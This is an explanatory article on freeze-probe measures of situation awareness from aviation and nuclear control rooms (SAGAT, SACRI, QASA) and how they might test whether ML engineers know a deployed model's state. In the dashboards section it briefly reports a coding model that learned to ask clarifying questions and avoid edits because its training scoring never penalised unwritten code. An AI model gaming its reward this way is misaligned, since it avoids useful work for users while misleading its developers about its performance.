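# Freeze-probe tests of whether machine learning engineers understand the state of a deployed model

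## What situation awareness is and what a deployed model's state consists of

Companies run machine learning (ML) models in search engines, fraud checks, chat assistants and coding tools. An ML engineer or data scientist usually looks after each model once it is in use, and the employer assumes that this person knows what the model is doing now. Asking them gives only weak evidence of this, because people misjudge how much they know. Good results are weak evidence too, since a model can run well for months while the person in charge has lost track of it.

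Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, met the same problem with pilots. They say a pilot needs situation awareness, which is a person's current knowledge of what is happening in the system they run, what it means and what will happen next. In one test of it, the freeze probe, researchers stop a simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask the operator about the situation at that moment. To try this on ML engineers, researchers need a working definition of awareness and an account of what there is to be aware of in a model that is serving users.

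### Three levels of awareness

The most widely used definition of situation awareness comes from the researcher Mica Endsley. It has three levels: "the perception of the elements in the environment", the comprehension of what they mean, and the projection of their status into the near future (from a 1988 paper, quoted in de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018, *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*). *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) illustrates these levels with an air traffic controller, who has to keep aircraft from colliding.

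At Level 1 the controller perceives facts, such as which aircraft are in the sector and where each one is. At Level 2 the controller understands what the facts mean, such as that a pilot plans to turn north and there is a storm in the way. At Level 3, projection, the controller works out whether the aircraft's path will cross another's, and acts on the answer. Then the aircraft move, the Level 1 facts go out of date, and the controller has to start again.

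A person can have good awareness at one level and poor awareness at another. Green and colleagues describe an experiment of Endsley's in which operators who supervised a fully automated system understood the situation less well (Level 2) than operators who had partial automation or none. This finding is relevant to ML engineers because they mostly supervise a process that runs without them.

Situation awareness covers only what an operator needs to know for their goals and the decisions that serve them, so it has to be specified for a particular job. A controller, for example, does not need to know what the passengers are eating. Good awareness makes good decisions more likely but does not guarantee them, and Green and colleagues advise against inferring awareness from performance alone. The concept is now standard in human factors, although de Winter and colleagues note that it has had critics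 throughout its history.

### Knowing how a system works and knowing what it is doing

A mental model is a person's lasting picture of how a system works. A pilot with a sound mental model of an autopilot may be able to explain every mode in a classroom and still lack situation awareness a few minutes from the runway, because the pilot doesn't know which mode the autopilot is in.

Writers in the field do not always distinguish situation awareness from mental models. Green and colleagues cite a definition in which Endsley calls situation awareness a mental model of the current state of the environment. Reserving "mental model" for a lasting understanding of a system is more useful, because the two kinds of knowledge fail for different reasons. Training can correct a poor mental model, but it does little for a well-trained operator who missed a change ten minutes ago.

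*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) collects questions that pilots ask when they recount incidents with cockpit automation, such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Woods and Sarter trace these surprises to a mismatch between what the crew believes the automation will do and what it is set up to do. They say the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew's mental models have gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing. Crews generally discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's odd behavior, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays. By then there was sometimes little time to recover.

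The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in July 2013 combined the two kinds of failure. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, describes what happened. The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach. The pilot at the controls chose an autopilot mode to bring it down faster, but the aircraft was below the altitude selected on the autopilot, so the automation began a climb. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally manages engine power, into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the change. The aircraft slowed, sank below its path and hit a seawall, and three passengers died.

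The crew's failure to notice that the autothrottle had switched to HOLD was a Level 1 failure. But the NTSB also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately, which made the error more likely, so the crew's mental model was probably weak as well. Asking the crew at that moment which mode the autothrottle was in would have tested their awareness, while an instructor could test their mental model at any time by asking what HOLD does.

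The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of US researchers, makes the same distinction. It separates real-time displays, which support awareness of what an AI system is doing, from explanations of its past decisions, which in fast-moving work mainly improve the user's mental model for next time. The committee also regards awareness of an AI system's status and of its current and projected performance as critical for effective oversight.

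### The four parts of a deployed model's state

A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. Deployment puts the model on servers, where users or other software send it inputs. In the full sense, a deployed model is the trained model plus everything between it and those users: settings, prompts, data pipelines and servers.

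Looking after a deployed model is continuous work. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 ML engineers from different companies, who worked on applications including chatbots, autonomous vehicles and finance. The researchers had expected the work after deployment to be fairly easy to automate, but found the opposite. The engineers took turns on call, inspected alerts about data quality, wrote rules to block bad outputs and released changes to a growing share of users.

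A deployed model's state at a given moment has four parts: its version and weights, its serving settings and prompts, the incoming traffic, and its behaviour on that traffic.

The version is a name or number that identifies one exact set of weights, so it seems the easiest of these to know. Staged release complicates this a little, because two versions may be live for some hours or days, each answering different users.

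Serving settings and prompts cover whatever the operator can change without retraining. For a language model, they include the system prompt (standing instructions sent with each user's message), the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, the tools it can call, and the rules for what it keeps from earlier in a conversation. This category also includes the code that prepares inputs. Shankar and colleagues recount a principle that engineers at Google drew from their own systems, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In their example, changing the default value of one input variable from 0 to −1 may drastically shift the behaviour of the whole system.

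Incoming traffic is the number of requests that users and other programs are sending, and the languages, lengths and subjects of those requests. The engineer controls little of this.

Behaviour is what the model does with the traffic, including how often it is right, how often it refuses and how long it takes. The other three parts determine it, apart from random variation, but nobody can calculate it from them in advance, so the engineer has to observe it.

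Of the four, the weights usually change least often. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) as built on weights that their operators fix at deployment and update "infrequently, if at all". They attribute this to the cost of training, the risk that new learning will damage old abilities, and the need to repeat safety and quality tests after every update. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the last of these as the main burden. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, security reviews and outside sign-offs that all refer to one particular set of weights, so they no longer describe the model in use once its weights change.

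Some deployed models get new weights regularly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the AI coding company Cursor, describes a process that trains the company's coding model on users' reactions and can release new weights as often as every five hours. Many of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed also retrain their models on a schedule to keep up with changing data. Even so, the weights don't change between releases. If a model behaves differently at three o'clock than it did at noon, and nobody has released a new version, the cause is most likely the settings or the traffic.

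Settings alone can greatly change how a deployed model behaves. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for more than an hour, and a new line in the system prompt had capped the length of replies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights stayed the same throughout. An engineer who knew only the version number would have had no reason to expect a difference.

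A store of notes outside the model can instead improve its performance. Tablan and colleagues gave agents with frozen weights a memory of lessons from earlier attempts at simulated bank-service tasks. When the memory drew on corrections to failed attempts, one model's success rate rose from about 25% to 40%. The contents of such a memory are therefore also part of the deployed model's state, and they grow with use.

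### Drift, slices, dashboards and delayed labels

Four ideas from ML practice recur whenever engineers talk about the state of a deployed model.

Drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives, or in how inputs relate to correct outputs. The inputs to a bank's assistant change when the bank opens in a new country and customers start asking questions in a new language. If the bank changes its fees, customers may ask the same question as last month, but the correct answer is different. The model itself stays the same in both cases. Drift is the usual reason for scheduled retraining, and it can be slow enough that no single day looks unusual.

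A slice is a subset of inputs that share a property, such as one language or one customer group. An average can hide a decline in a small slice. Suppose 95% of an assistant's requests are in English and 5% in Portuguese, and that it answers 92% of the English requests and 90% of the Portuguese ones correctly. After an update, accuracy rises to 93% in English and falls to 75% in Portuguese, but overall accuracy still rises, from 91.9% to 92.1%. Combining slices can also make faults harder to identify. The three Claude Code changes affected different slices of traffic on different dates, and Anthropic reports that their combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, which was hard at first to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

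A typical ML dashboard charts the number of requests, response times, error rates and a few measures of input and output quality, and sends an alert when a value crosses a limit. The team usually decides what to include, whereas a manufacturer designs and a regulator approves a pilot's instrument panel. A well-chosen chart can reveal an unintended change. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that their model's rate of edits was falling. They found that their training process was rewarding the model for asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the scoring never penalised it for code it had not written. Too many alerts can also be a problem, and the engineers in the study by Shankar and colleagues complained of alert fatigue.

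In machine learning, a label is the correct output for a given input, and it often arrives late. A fraud model classifies a card payment in a fraction of a second, but the bank may learn that the classification was wrong only weeks later, when the cardholder disputes the charge. Until then, nobody knows how accurate the model is on today's payments. Feedback on Cursor's coding model comes much sooner, mostly within an hour of a suggested edit, though Jackson and colleagues expect longer gaps as agents take on longer tasks. Much of this evidence is also indirect. Tablan and colleagues list signals such as whether a customer accepted a solution or whether a worker had to edit a draft before sending it, but a customer can accept a wrong answer.

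### Two assumptions from aviation

The freeze probe comes from aviation and rests on two assumptions. One is that someone can list the things worth knowing. Test designers make this list through goal-directed task analysis. They interview experts in the job, set out the operator's goals and the decisions each goal requires, and record what the operator must perceive, understand and project to make each decision. They draw the test questions from that record. Green and colleagues warn that the analysis takes a lot of time and effort, but expect a thorough one to identify all the information that people in the role need.

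The other assumption is that testers can determine the true value of each item. De Winter and colleagues describe scoring as comparing the operator's answers with a "ground truth" about aspects of the task that the testers defined beforehand. In a flight simulator this is simple, because the computer that generates the flight holds the altitude, airspeed and autothrottle mode at the instant of the freeze. Outside a simulator, testers need accurate records of what happened, either at once or soon after the event. For a deployed model, they would need accurate records of the version, settings, traffic and behaviour at the moment the engineer's screen went blank.

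## How a freeze probe is run in a flight simulator

Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in the late 1980s at Northrop, an American maker of military aircraft, which used it to compare designs for fighter displays and avionics. Kills and losses were a poor basis for such comparisons because, as Endsley (1994) explains in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making*, a display can improve a pilot's awareness without improving results, which also depend on tactics, workload and decisions. Asking pilots to rate their own awareness was not much better. In a test of an air-to-air missile, the ratings pilots gave afterwards closely followed how well they had performed.

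With SAGAT, experimenters freeze the flight, question the pilot and then let the flight resume. Endsley describes the procedure and gives reasons for most of its rules in a chapter of Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). Researchers still use SAGAT to evaluate other measures. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025), for example, tested whether recordings of brain activity could predict people's SAGAT scores.

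### From a pilot's goals to a bank of queries

The list of things a pilot must know comes from a goal-directed task analysis. *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for Commercial Airline Pilots* (Endsley, Farley and colleagues, 1998) describes one based on separate interviews with two working airline pilots, held over many sessions of one to four hours. The early sessions established the pilots' main goals, and later ones covered in detail goals such as avoiding hazardous weather. Both pilots corrected the results until they were satisfied that the analysis covered the job. The researchers then sent it to ten other airline pilots, six of whom returned comments.

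Two of their ground rules affect what pilots can be asked. They left out static knowledge, such as procedures, and kept to information that changes during a flight, because a query about a procedure would test the pilot's training rather than their awareness. They also recorded what a pilot would ideally know, whether or not any instrument shows it, so a pilot can get a query wrong because the cockpit never displayed the answer. Such errors are useful for comparing cockpits, but it would be unfair to count them against the pilot.

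The analysis that Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, made with eight controllers shows how one goal leads to queries at all three levels. One of a controller's goals is to keep aircraft apart, which involves judging whether the vertical distance between two aircraft meets the limit. For that the controller needs to know each aircraft's altitude and rate of climb or descent (Level 1), the current distance between them and how it compares with the limit (Level 2), and the distance there will be further along their routes (Level 3). A test designer could turn this into three queries:

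- What is this aircraft's altitude?
- Which aircraft are closer together than the rules allow?
- Which aircraft will be too close in the next few minutes if nobody changes course?

Pilots answer by marking a scale or choosing from fixed categories. In the fighter version of SAGAT, they answer one query by marking an aircraft's altitude on a scale from 0 to 70,000 feet. Endsley preferred these formats because they prompt the memory, whereas pilots asked to describe the situation would have to recall everything unaided.

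### Running the freezes

Before the test, the experimenters explain the procedure and how to answer each query, then halt several practice flights. Three to five practice freezes are usually enough. Without practice, a pilot might answer wrongly only because the question format was unfamiliar. The experimenters also tell the pilots to fly as they normally would and to treat the queries as secondary.

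The freezes come at random times. In earlier studies, when freezes coincided with particular events or came at the same point in every trial, participants worked out the pattern and could prepare. The freeze itself could also alert them that something was happening. Endsley adds two informal limits. No freeze comes in the first three to five minutes, because the pilot needs time to build a picture of the situation, and no two freezes come within a minute of each other, presumably to give the situation time to change. Because the timing is random, some freezes fall in quiet periods. The experimenters accept this, and can separate quiet moments from busy ones in the analysis.

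The pilot must not see any display during a freeze, or the test would measure how well the pilot can look things up. People flying in the same simulation all stop and restart together, and they may not talk to each other during the freeze. Pilots who are unsure should guess. Endsley argues that people rely on experience and default assumptions when they make real decisions, so the test should capture informed guesses too.

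Each freeze lasts for a fixed time, and the flight then resumes even if some queries remain. In Endsley's experiments, flights that resumed had up to three freezes per trial, each lasting up to two minutes. A separate test of memory used freezes of up to five or six minutes, but those flights did not resume.

The procedure requires a simulator because nobody can freeze a real aircraft. Endsley suggests that one pilot could answer queries during a real flight while another flies the aircraft, but advises extreme caution.

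### Why the queries come from the whole bank

A freeze is usually too short for the whole query bank, so a computer draws a random sample each time. The queries can be about anything a pilot ought to know, even in a test of a new altitude display, so that pilots can't prepare for a particular topic. Endsley's main objection to asking only about altitude is that people shift their attention to what they expect to be tested on. After a few freezes, the pilots would watch altitude more closely and other things less, and the new display would appear to have improved their awareness.

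Improving one kind of awareness can reduce another, even when nobody is preparing for a test. Endsley's 1994 chapter reports that a three-dimensional display made pilots more aware of other aircraft's altitude but less aware of their range and bearing. An experimenter who had asked only about altitude would have recommended the display without knowing about this loss.

Pilots should answer a query even if it seems irrelevant to what they are doing, because something that seems secondary can become urgent without their noticing. Endsley and colleagues give the example of a DC-8 preparing to land at Portland, Oregon, in December 1978. The crew circled while they tried to diagnose a landing gear fault, and the captain failed to recognise that fuel was running low. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Queries limited to the crew's immediate concern would have covered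 the landing gear but not the fuel. Asking only about urgent matters would also give pilots hints about what to look for when the displays came back.

Endsley allows the experimenters to drop a query about something the simulator cannot reproduce, such as an aircraft malfunction. They can also include the same few queries in every freeze, provided that they still draw others at random from the rest of the bank.

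### Marking the answers

The simulator logs the true values at each freeze, but the log cannot supply every answer, especially at Levels 2 and 3, where the correct answer may be a judgement about what the facts mean. An experienced observer with access to all the information answers the remaining queries as a person with perfect knowledge would.

Even a fighter simulator's records may be enough to score only some of the queries. In one of Endsley's experiments at Northrop, the experimenters could score ten of the 26 queries against these records. The simulator had not supplied suitable data for another eleven, and the remaining five needed subjective judgement. The ten were mostly about Level 1 facts, such as heading, airspeed and fuel, so they covered little of what the pilots understood or expected.

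The experimenters score an answer as right if it falls within a tolerance band around the true value, and as wrong otherwise. In Endsley's example, a ground speed is right if it is within 10 miles per hour of the actual one. This is simpler than working with the size of each error, but the result depends on the width of the band, which somebody has to choose for each query. If the pilot does not answer a query, the experimenters count it as wrong, but they ignore queries they did not ask at that freeze.

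These rules lose some information. On a query with three equally likely options, a pilot who knows nothing will get about a third of the answers right by guessing. A pilot who knows they have lost track of an aircraft gets the same mark as one who is confidently wrong, although the first is more likely to check. Taylor and Selcon, in *Situation in Mind*, argue that good situation awareness includes knowing what one does not know. SAGAT's marking records this only if a test designer adds a question about confidence.

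### Comparing the scores

The experimenters then calculate the proportion of right answers to each query under each condition, such as the old display and the new one. Endsley suggests several methods for testing whether the proportions differ by more than chance, including analysis of variance. This method assumes that scores have the same variance in every condition, but the variance of a proportion depends on the proportion itself. If the true proportion of right answers is p and there are n answers, the variance of the observed proportion is p(1 − p)/n, which is greatest when p is one half and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1.

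The usual remedy is to transform the proportions first. Endsley's 1995 chapter gives the correction as V = arcsine(Y), where Y is the proportion, but the standard form takes the square root first: V = arcsine(√Y). Warton and Hui (2011), in *The arcsine is asinine*, show that the variance is then approximately 1/(4n) for any p. Without the square root, the variance still depends on p. By the same approximation, it would be p/((1 + p)n), which is about five times as large when 90% of answers are right as when 10% are.

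Even the standard form works poorly when a proportion is close to 0 or 1, and it equalises the variance only if every proportion is based on the same number of answers, which is unlikely when queries are sampled at random. Warton and Hui recommend logistic regression instead, which models the chance of a right answer directly. It can also include a separate term for each participant, which matters in SAGAT because one pilot's answers tend to resemble each other. The choice of method can change the conclusion, as it did when Warton and Hui reanalysed data on which groups of night-feeding fish had empty stomachs. The difference between groups was not significant after the arcsine transformation (p = 0.061) but was significant with logistic regression (p = 0.022).

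### How many answers a comparison needs

Endsley reports that 30 to 60 samplings of each query under each condition have been adequate when the same people take part in every condition. If half the answers are right, the standard error (the typical distance between an observed proportion and the true one) is √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points, with 30 samplings and about 6.5 points with 60.

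Comparing two displays is less precise because both proportions contain error. If the answers are independent, the displays' results on a query must differ by about 25 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level with 30 samplings each, or by about 18 points with 60. Testing the same pilots on both displays can reduce these figures, since differences between pilots then matter less. Still, the advice suits a search for large improvements, and an experimenter could easily miss a rise in right answers from 50% to 60%.

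Collecting this many answers requires many flights. Suppose a bank has 26 queries and each freeze has time for ten. Each query then comes up in about 38% of freezes, so asking every query 30 times takes about 78 freezes, counting each pilot's freeze separately. With three freezes per flight, six pilots would each need to fly five times for each display, or nine times to have every query asked 60 times.

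Adding together the scores on related queries gives a more reliable score from the same amount of flying. Fracker (1991), in *Measures of Situation Awareness*, a review for the US Air Force, notes that a sum becomes more reliable as it includes more correlated observations. The difference between two such scores is less reliable, because subtraction removes what they have in common and leaves mostly random error. Fracker therefore favours totals over profiles of strengths and weaknesses. But a total could have hidden the trade-off in the three-dimensional display, where awareness of altitude rose and awareness of range and bearing fell. To detect such trade-offs, an experimenter needs to ask each query enough times.

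### Whether freezes change how pilots fly

A freeze might disturb the flying it interrupts. Endsley first tested this at Northrop with 25 former fighter pilots, who flew in teams of six, two against four. The simulator stopped one, two or three times in a trial, for half a minute, one minute or two minutes. Across 90 trials with freezes and 30 without, neither the number nor the length of the freezes had a significant effect on kills or losses. Endsley noticed a weakness in this design. The freezes interrupted both sides, so if they harmed everyone's flying equally, the balance of kills and losses might not have changed.

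A later experiment, reported in the 1995 chapter, put one pilot against four computer-controlled aircraft. It also tested whether pilots fly differently when they merely expect a freeze. Six former fighter pilots flew five trials in each of three conditions, 90 trials in all. In one condition they knew there would be no freeze. In the other two they knew there might be one, but the simulator froze in only one of them, for two minutes.

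Pilots made almost the same number of kills in all three conditions (F(2, 87) = 0.15, p = 0.861). They were shot down slightly more often when they expected a freeze that did not happen, but the differences in losses were not significant either (F(2, 87) = 1.53, p = 0.223). Afterwards, the pilots said they had paid no attention to whether a freeze was possible.

With 30 trials in each condition, the experiment could reliably have detected only a large effect. Suppose pilots lose their aircraft in 30% of ordinary trials. Freezes would have to raise that figure to about 65% for a comparison between two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level. Even if two conditions had the same average number of kills, the true averages could plausibly differ by up to about half a standard deviation in either direction. Both calculations treat the 90 trials as independent, as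 Endsley's analysis did, although only six people flew them. The result makes it unlikely that freezes severely harm a pilot's performance, but they could still do moderate harm.

Endsley acknowledges that it is difficult to prove the absence of an effect, but is reassured by similar results in several other studies. The 1995 chapter also recommends that experimenters who measure performance and awareness together run half the trials without freezes. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) still lists intrusion among the method's disadvantages, along with the concern that it may test memory instead of awareness.

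### How long the answers last

People usually lose unrehearsed information from short-term memory within about 30 seconds. If awareness faded that fast, an experimenter would have time for only a few queries before the answers became worthless. Endsley tested whether it did with twelve former fighter pilots at Northrop, in the experiment whose bank held 26 queries. They flew 15 trials in two teams of six. Each trial stopped once, and every pilot then answered the whole bank in a random order, so each query came up sometimes early in a freeze and sometimes late. Each query received about 90 answers.

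For each of the ten queries whose answers could be checked against the simulator's records, Endsley plotted error size against the time since the freeze. If memory were fading, errors should have begun to grow after 30 to 60 seconds, but none of the ten queries showed a significant increase over the five to six minutes of answering. Endsley attributes this to pilots storing task-relevant information in long-term memory, whereas laboratory studies of forgetting typically use meaningless material such as nonsense words.

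The finding supports freezes of a few minutes for experienced pilots answering mostly Level 1 queries. It is weaker evidence about the first few seconds, because anything the pilots forgot before answering the first query would raise every error equally and leave the trend flat. A long freeze may also give people time to work out answers they did not have when the screens went blank. Fracker warns against confusing such answers with what people knew before the freeze, and compares the two kinds of knowledge to those of an armchair general and a battlefield general. Endsley adds that the pilots spent the whole freeze answering queries, so their memories might not have lasted as well if they had been kept waiting or given other work first.

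## How nuclear control rooms adapted the freeze probe

Queries are harder to write for a nuclear plant than for a fighter aircraft. The plant's instruments record thousands of parameters, such as pressures, temperatures and water levels, and operators in a distant control room know the plant almost entirely through these readings. Many of the parameters change slowly, and a water level may drift for minutes before anyone can tell from the display.

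Disturbances also spread from one subsystem to another. In *Distributed situation awareness in nuclear, process, and maritime domains*, Nazir, Rodrigues Carvalho and colleagues (2015) attribute several industrial accidents to a poor understanding of how subsystems are connected. In a pressurised water reactor, water carries heat from the core around a closed primary loop to the steam generators, where a separate supply of water boils and drives the turbine. If a tube in a steam generator breaks, the primary loop loses water, the steam generator gains it, and radioactivity gets into the steam, so a single fault changes readings in several parts of the plant. A fault can also damage the instruments. In *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors*, Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau (2000) simulated an accident in which a leak of reactor coolant caused instrument malfunctions in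 the control room.

### From values to trends

In the 1990s, researchers at Norway's Institutt for energiteknikk, which has a control room laboratory at Halden, wanted to compare alarm systems and other displays. They could already measure how fast operators detected a fault and how accurately they diagnosed it, but not what the operators knew in between. To measure that, they adapted SAGAT into the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI). Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø describe it in a chapter of Garland and Endsley's collection.

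SACRI covers 35 parameters that disturbances affect. Operators and other experts from the Loviisa plant in Finland, the model for the Halden simulator, helped to choose them. Each parameter has three queries, about the past, present and future, for a total of 105. One parameter is the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the primary loop under pressure. Operators answer the question "how has the level in the pressuriser developed?" in comparison with the recent past. They also judge how the current level compares with normal and predict how it will develop over the next few minutes. For each query, they choose from fixed answers such as "increase", "same" and "decrease".

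Operators answer all of the queries without giving a number. An operator who watches dozens of slow-moving readings has little reason to memorise them, but needs to notice when a level is falling. The query about the present also tests some understanding, because the operator has to know what is normal. Questions about trends still need a tolerance band, because somebody has to decide how far a level must move before "same" becomes a wrong answer.

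A typical scenario lasts about two hours and contains several disturbances. At each freeze the experimenters ask 12 queries, which a computer draws at random but spreads evenly across the plant's processes and the three time frames. They also ask how the operators see the situation in relation to their goals. The experimenters use these answers to interpret the others, but don't score them.

In one scenario the experimenters froze the simulator 13 times but asked each of the 105 queries only about 1.5 times on average. To ask every query 30 times, the lower end of Endsley's range, they would have needed more than 260 freezes. SACRI therefore combines the answers into a single score, and the experimenters learn little about any one parameter.

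### Scoring with signal detection

The percentage of right answers would be misleading when most parameters are steady. Suppose 80% of the queries concern steady parameters, and an operator who has paid no attention reports a change at random one time in ten. That operator will be right 74% of the time.

SACRI's scoring comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people distinguish a signal from background noise. The experimenters compare each answer with the simulator's logs and classify it as one of four outcomes:

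| | Operator reports a change | Operator reports no change |
|---|---|---|
| **Parameter changed significantly** | Hit | Miss |
| **Parameter did not change significantly** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the proportion of real changes that the operator reported. The false alarm rate, F, is the proportion of steady parameters for which the operator reported a change. The score, A' (pronounced "A prime"), combines the two. When H is at least as large as F,

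A' = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F)).

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means the operator cannot tell changing parameters from steady ones. If H = 0.75 and F = 0.25, the top of the fraction is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and the bottom is 4 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 2.25, so A' is about 0.83. For the inattentive operator, H and F are both 0.1, so the fraction is zero and A' is 0.5, even though 74% of the operator's answers are right.

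The best-known signal detection score is d', which assumes that the evidence for real and for false changes follows two bell curves of equal width. Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, prefer A' for measuring awareness. A' is more robust when there are few answers and, unlike d', can be calculated for a person who makes no mistakes. They add that A' also makes some assumptions.

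With only 12 queries, two answers can still change A' substantially. If six of the 12 parameters have changed, an operator with four hits and one false alarm scores 0.84, while one with three hits and two false alarms scores 0.65. Edgar and colleagues regard 20 queries per scenario as the minimum, because with fewer a handful of answers can dominate the score. Experimenters can reach that number by combining freezes, but then they can't see how awareness changed from one freeze to the next.

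The four outcomes also include no separate category for an operator who notices that a level is changing but gets the direction wrong. In a real plant, that mistake could be worse than not noticing the change.

### Four small studies

Collier and Follesø report four studies of SACRI. The first two used the same two licensed operators from Halden's reactor, whom the researchers had trained on the simulator. One operator scored higher than the other on all six disturbances, and had also done better on an earlier test of process knowledge and made more accurate diagnoses. In the second study, both operators scored lower as the disturbances became harder.

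The third study tested six members of the research staff, whom the researchers had ranked by competence in advance. The ranking largely agreed with the A' scores (absolute rank correlation 0.81, p = 0.05). Because the correlation was below 1, the two orders must have differed, although Collier and Follesø later describe them as the same. A' scores fell just after a disturbance began (t = 2.24, p < 0.05).

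The fourth study used Loviisa's training simulator, where one licensed crew scored higher than the unlicensed staff at Halden had (t = 3.01, p < 0.01). The comparison favoured the crew because they were working on a simulator of their own plant and answering queries that people from the plant had helped to choose.

Most of these results show that people who know a plant well score higher. A good measure of awareness would show this, but so would a test of mental models, because an expert who missed a change can sometimes work out what a level must be doing from how the plant behaves. The fall in scores after a disturbance is better evidence that the probe measures awareness, because the same people took the test before and after the disturbance and their understanding of the plant had not changed.

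Collier and Follesø also found no significant correlations between the scores for the past, present and future. They took this as evidence that SACRI measures separate components of awareness. But they appear to have had only 12 sets of scores, and a correlation in a sample that small has to reach about 0.58 to be significant. Unreliable scores can also correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing.

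In the third study, the staff had two alarm displays, a chronological text list and a graphical overview, and the researchers stopped the list from updating for parts of the scenarios. They divided the six people into two groups of three by qualifications and experience. When the list began updating again, the average A' of the better-qualified group unexpectedly fell from 0.81 to 0.62 (t = 2.9, p < 0.05), so more information seemed to have made them less aware. Collier and Follesø suggest that the two live displays together gave this group too much detail to take in quickly, but say the finding needs confirmation.

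There are good reasons to doubt this result. The data came from three people, and on a freeze with 12 queries a fall of that size can amount to two answers. It was also the only significant result among four comparisons. If the alarm list had no effect, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one significant result. The group's scores did not change when the list stopped updating, and Collier and Follesø mention individual graphs that seemed to show awareness falling at that point instead.

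### SACRI with working crews

Later researchers used SACRI with more operators. Some reactor manufacturers expected their new, more automated plants to need fewer people in the control room, and Hallbert and colleagues studied the effects of smaller crews in a report published by the US nuclear regulator. Eight crews from Loviisa worked through five accident scenarios, four in a simulated conventional plant and four in a simulated advanced one. The researchers measured awareness several times in each scenario, along with workload and teamwork, and separately assessed how well each crew controlled the accident. Crew size, plant type and the combination of the two affected the operators' performance. For research on staffing, the Halden team also modified SACRI to give each operator one score for their own area of responsibility and another for the whole plant.

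Kwok (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, used SACRI and two other measures with six crews from Forsmark 3 in Sweden. Operators who were new to an experimental display were about as aware of the situation as those using traditional displays, which have one indicator for each sensor. With only six crews, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

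Freeze probes can also detect differences that don't appear in task results. Ulrich (2017), in *The Development and Evaluation of Attention and Situation Awareness Measures*, gave queries modelled on SAGAT and SACRI to students and plant operators who were running a simplified simulation. The operators had better situation awareness than the students, although the two groups performed similarly. The exception was the first trial, where the operators performed worse, probably because habits from real plants interfered.

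### Bias and confidence

Two operators can have the same A' and make opposite kinds of mistake. If one reports 90% of the real changes and raises false alarms for 40% of the steady parameters, and another reports 60% of the real changes and raises false alarms for 10%, both have an A' of about 0.85. But the second misses four times as many real changes.

Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA), the technique that Edgar and colleagues describe, gives this tendency a score of its own. McGuinness, at the defence company BAE Systems, described an earlier version for military command exercises. People judge statements about the situation as true or false, then rate their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale from "guess" to "certain". Their A' score measures actual awareness, and their confidence ratings measure perceived awareness. The third score, B'', measures bias, the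 tendency to accept or reject information. When H is at least as large as F,

B'' = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)] / [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)].

Here H is the proportion of true statements that the person accepts, and F is the proportion of false ones. A negative B'' indicates a tendency to accept information, and a positive one a tendency to reject it. In the example above, one operator has a B'' of −0.45 and the other +0.45. The score is flawed because it falls to zero for anyone who is only guessing, even a person who accepts nearly every statement.

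Each false statement has to be wrong by more than the error allowed for that value, so the tolerance must be set when the query is written. If a pilot ought to know the aircraft's height to within 50 metres, for example, a false statement about height has to be off by more than 50 metres.

Edgar and colleagues use a simulated factory fire to show how to check a set of statements. A senior fire officer wrote 42 statements, including one that the factory had an asbestos roof, and recorded what would follow from a right or wrong answer to each. Two firefighters rated how important the statements were, and 35 others took the test. The researchers removed 11 statements. Six were not important enough, and the two raters disagreed about four more. Only about 10% of test-takers answered the eleventh correctly, perhaps because they and the officer had different ideas of what "a small amount of storage"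 meant.

Firefighters who knew one fact about the fire were no more likely to know the others (the test's internal consistency was −0.01, where 1 is the maximum). A total score on such a test is a poor measure of general awareness of the fire and depends heavily on which facts the officer chose.

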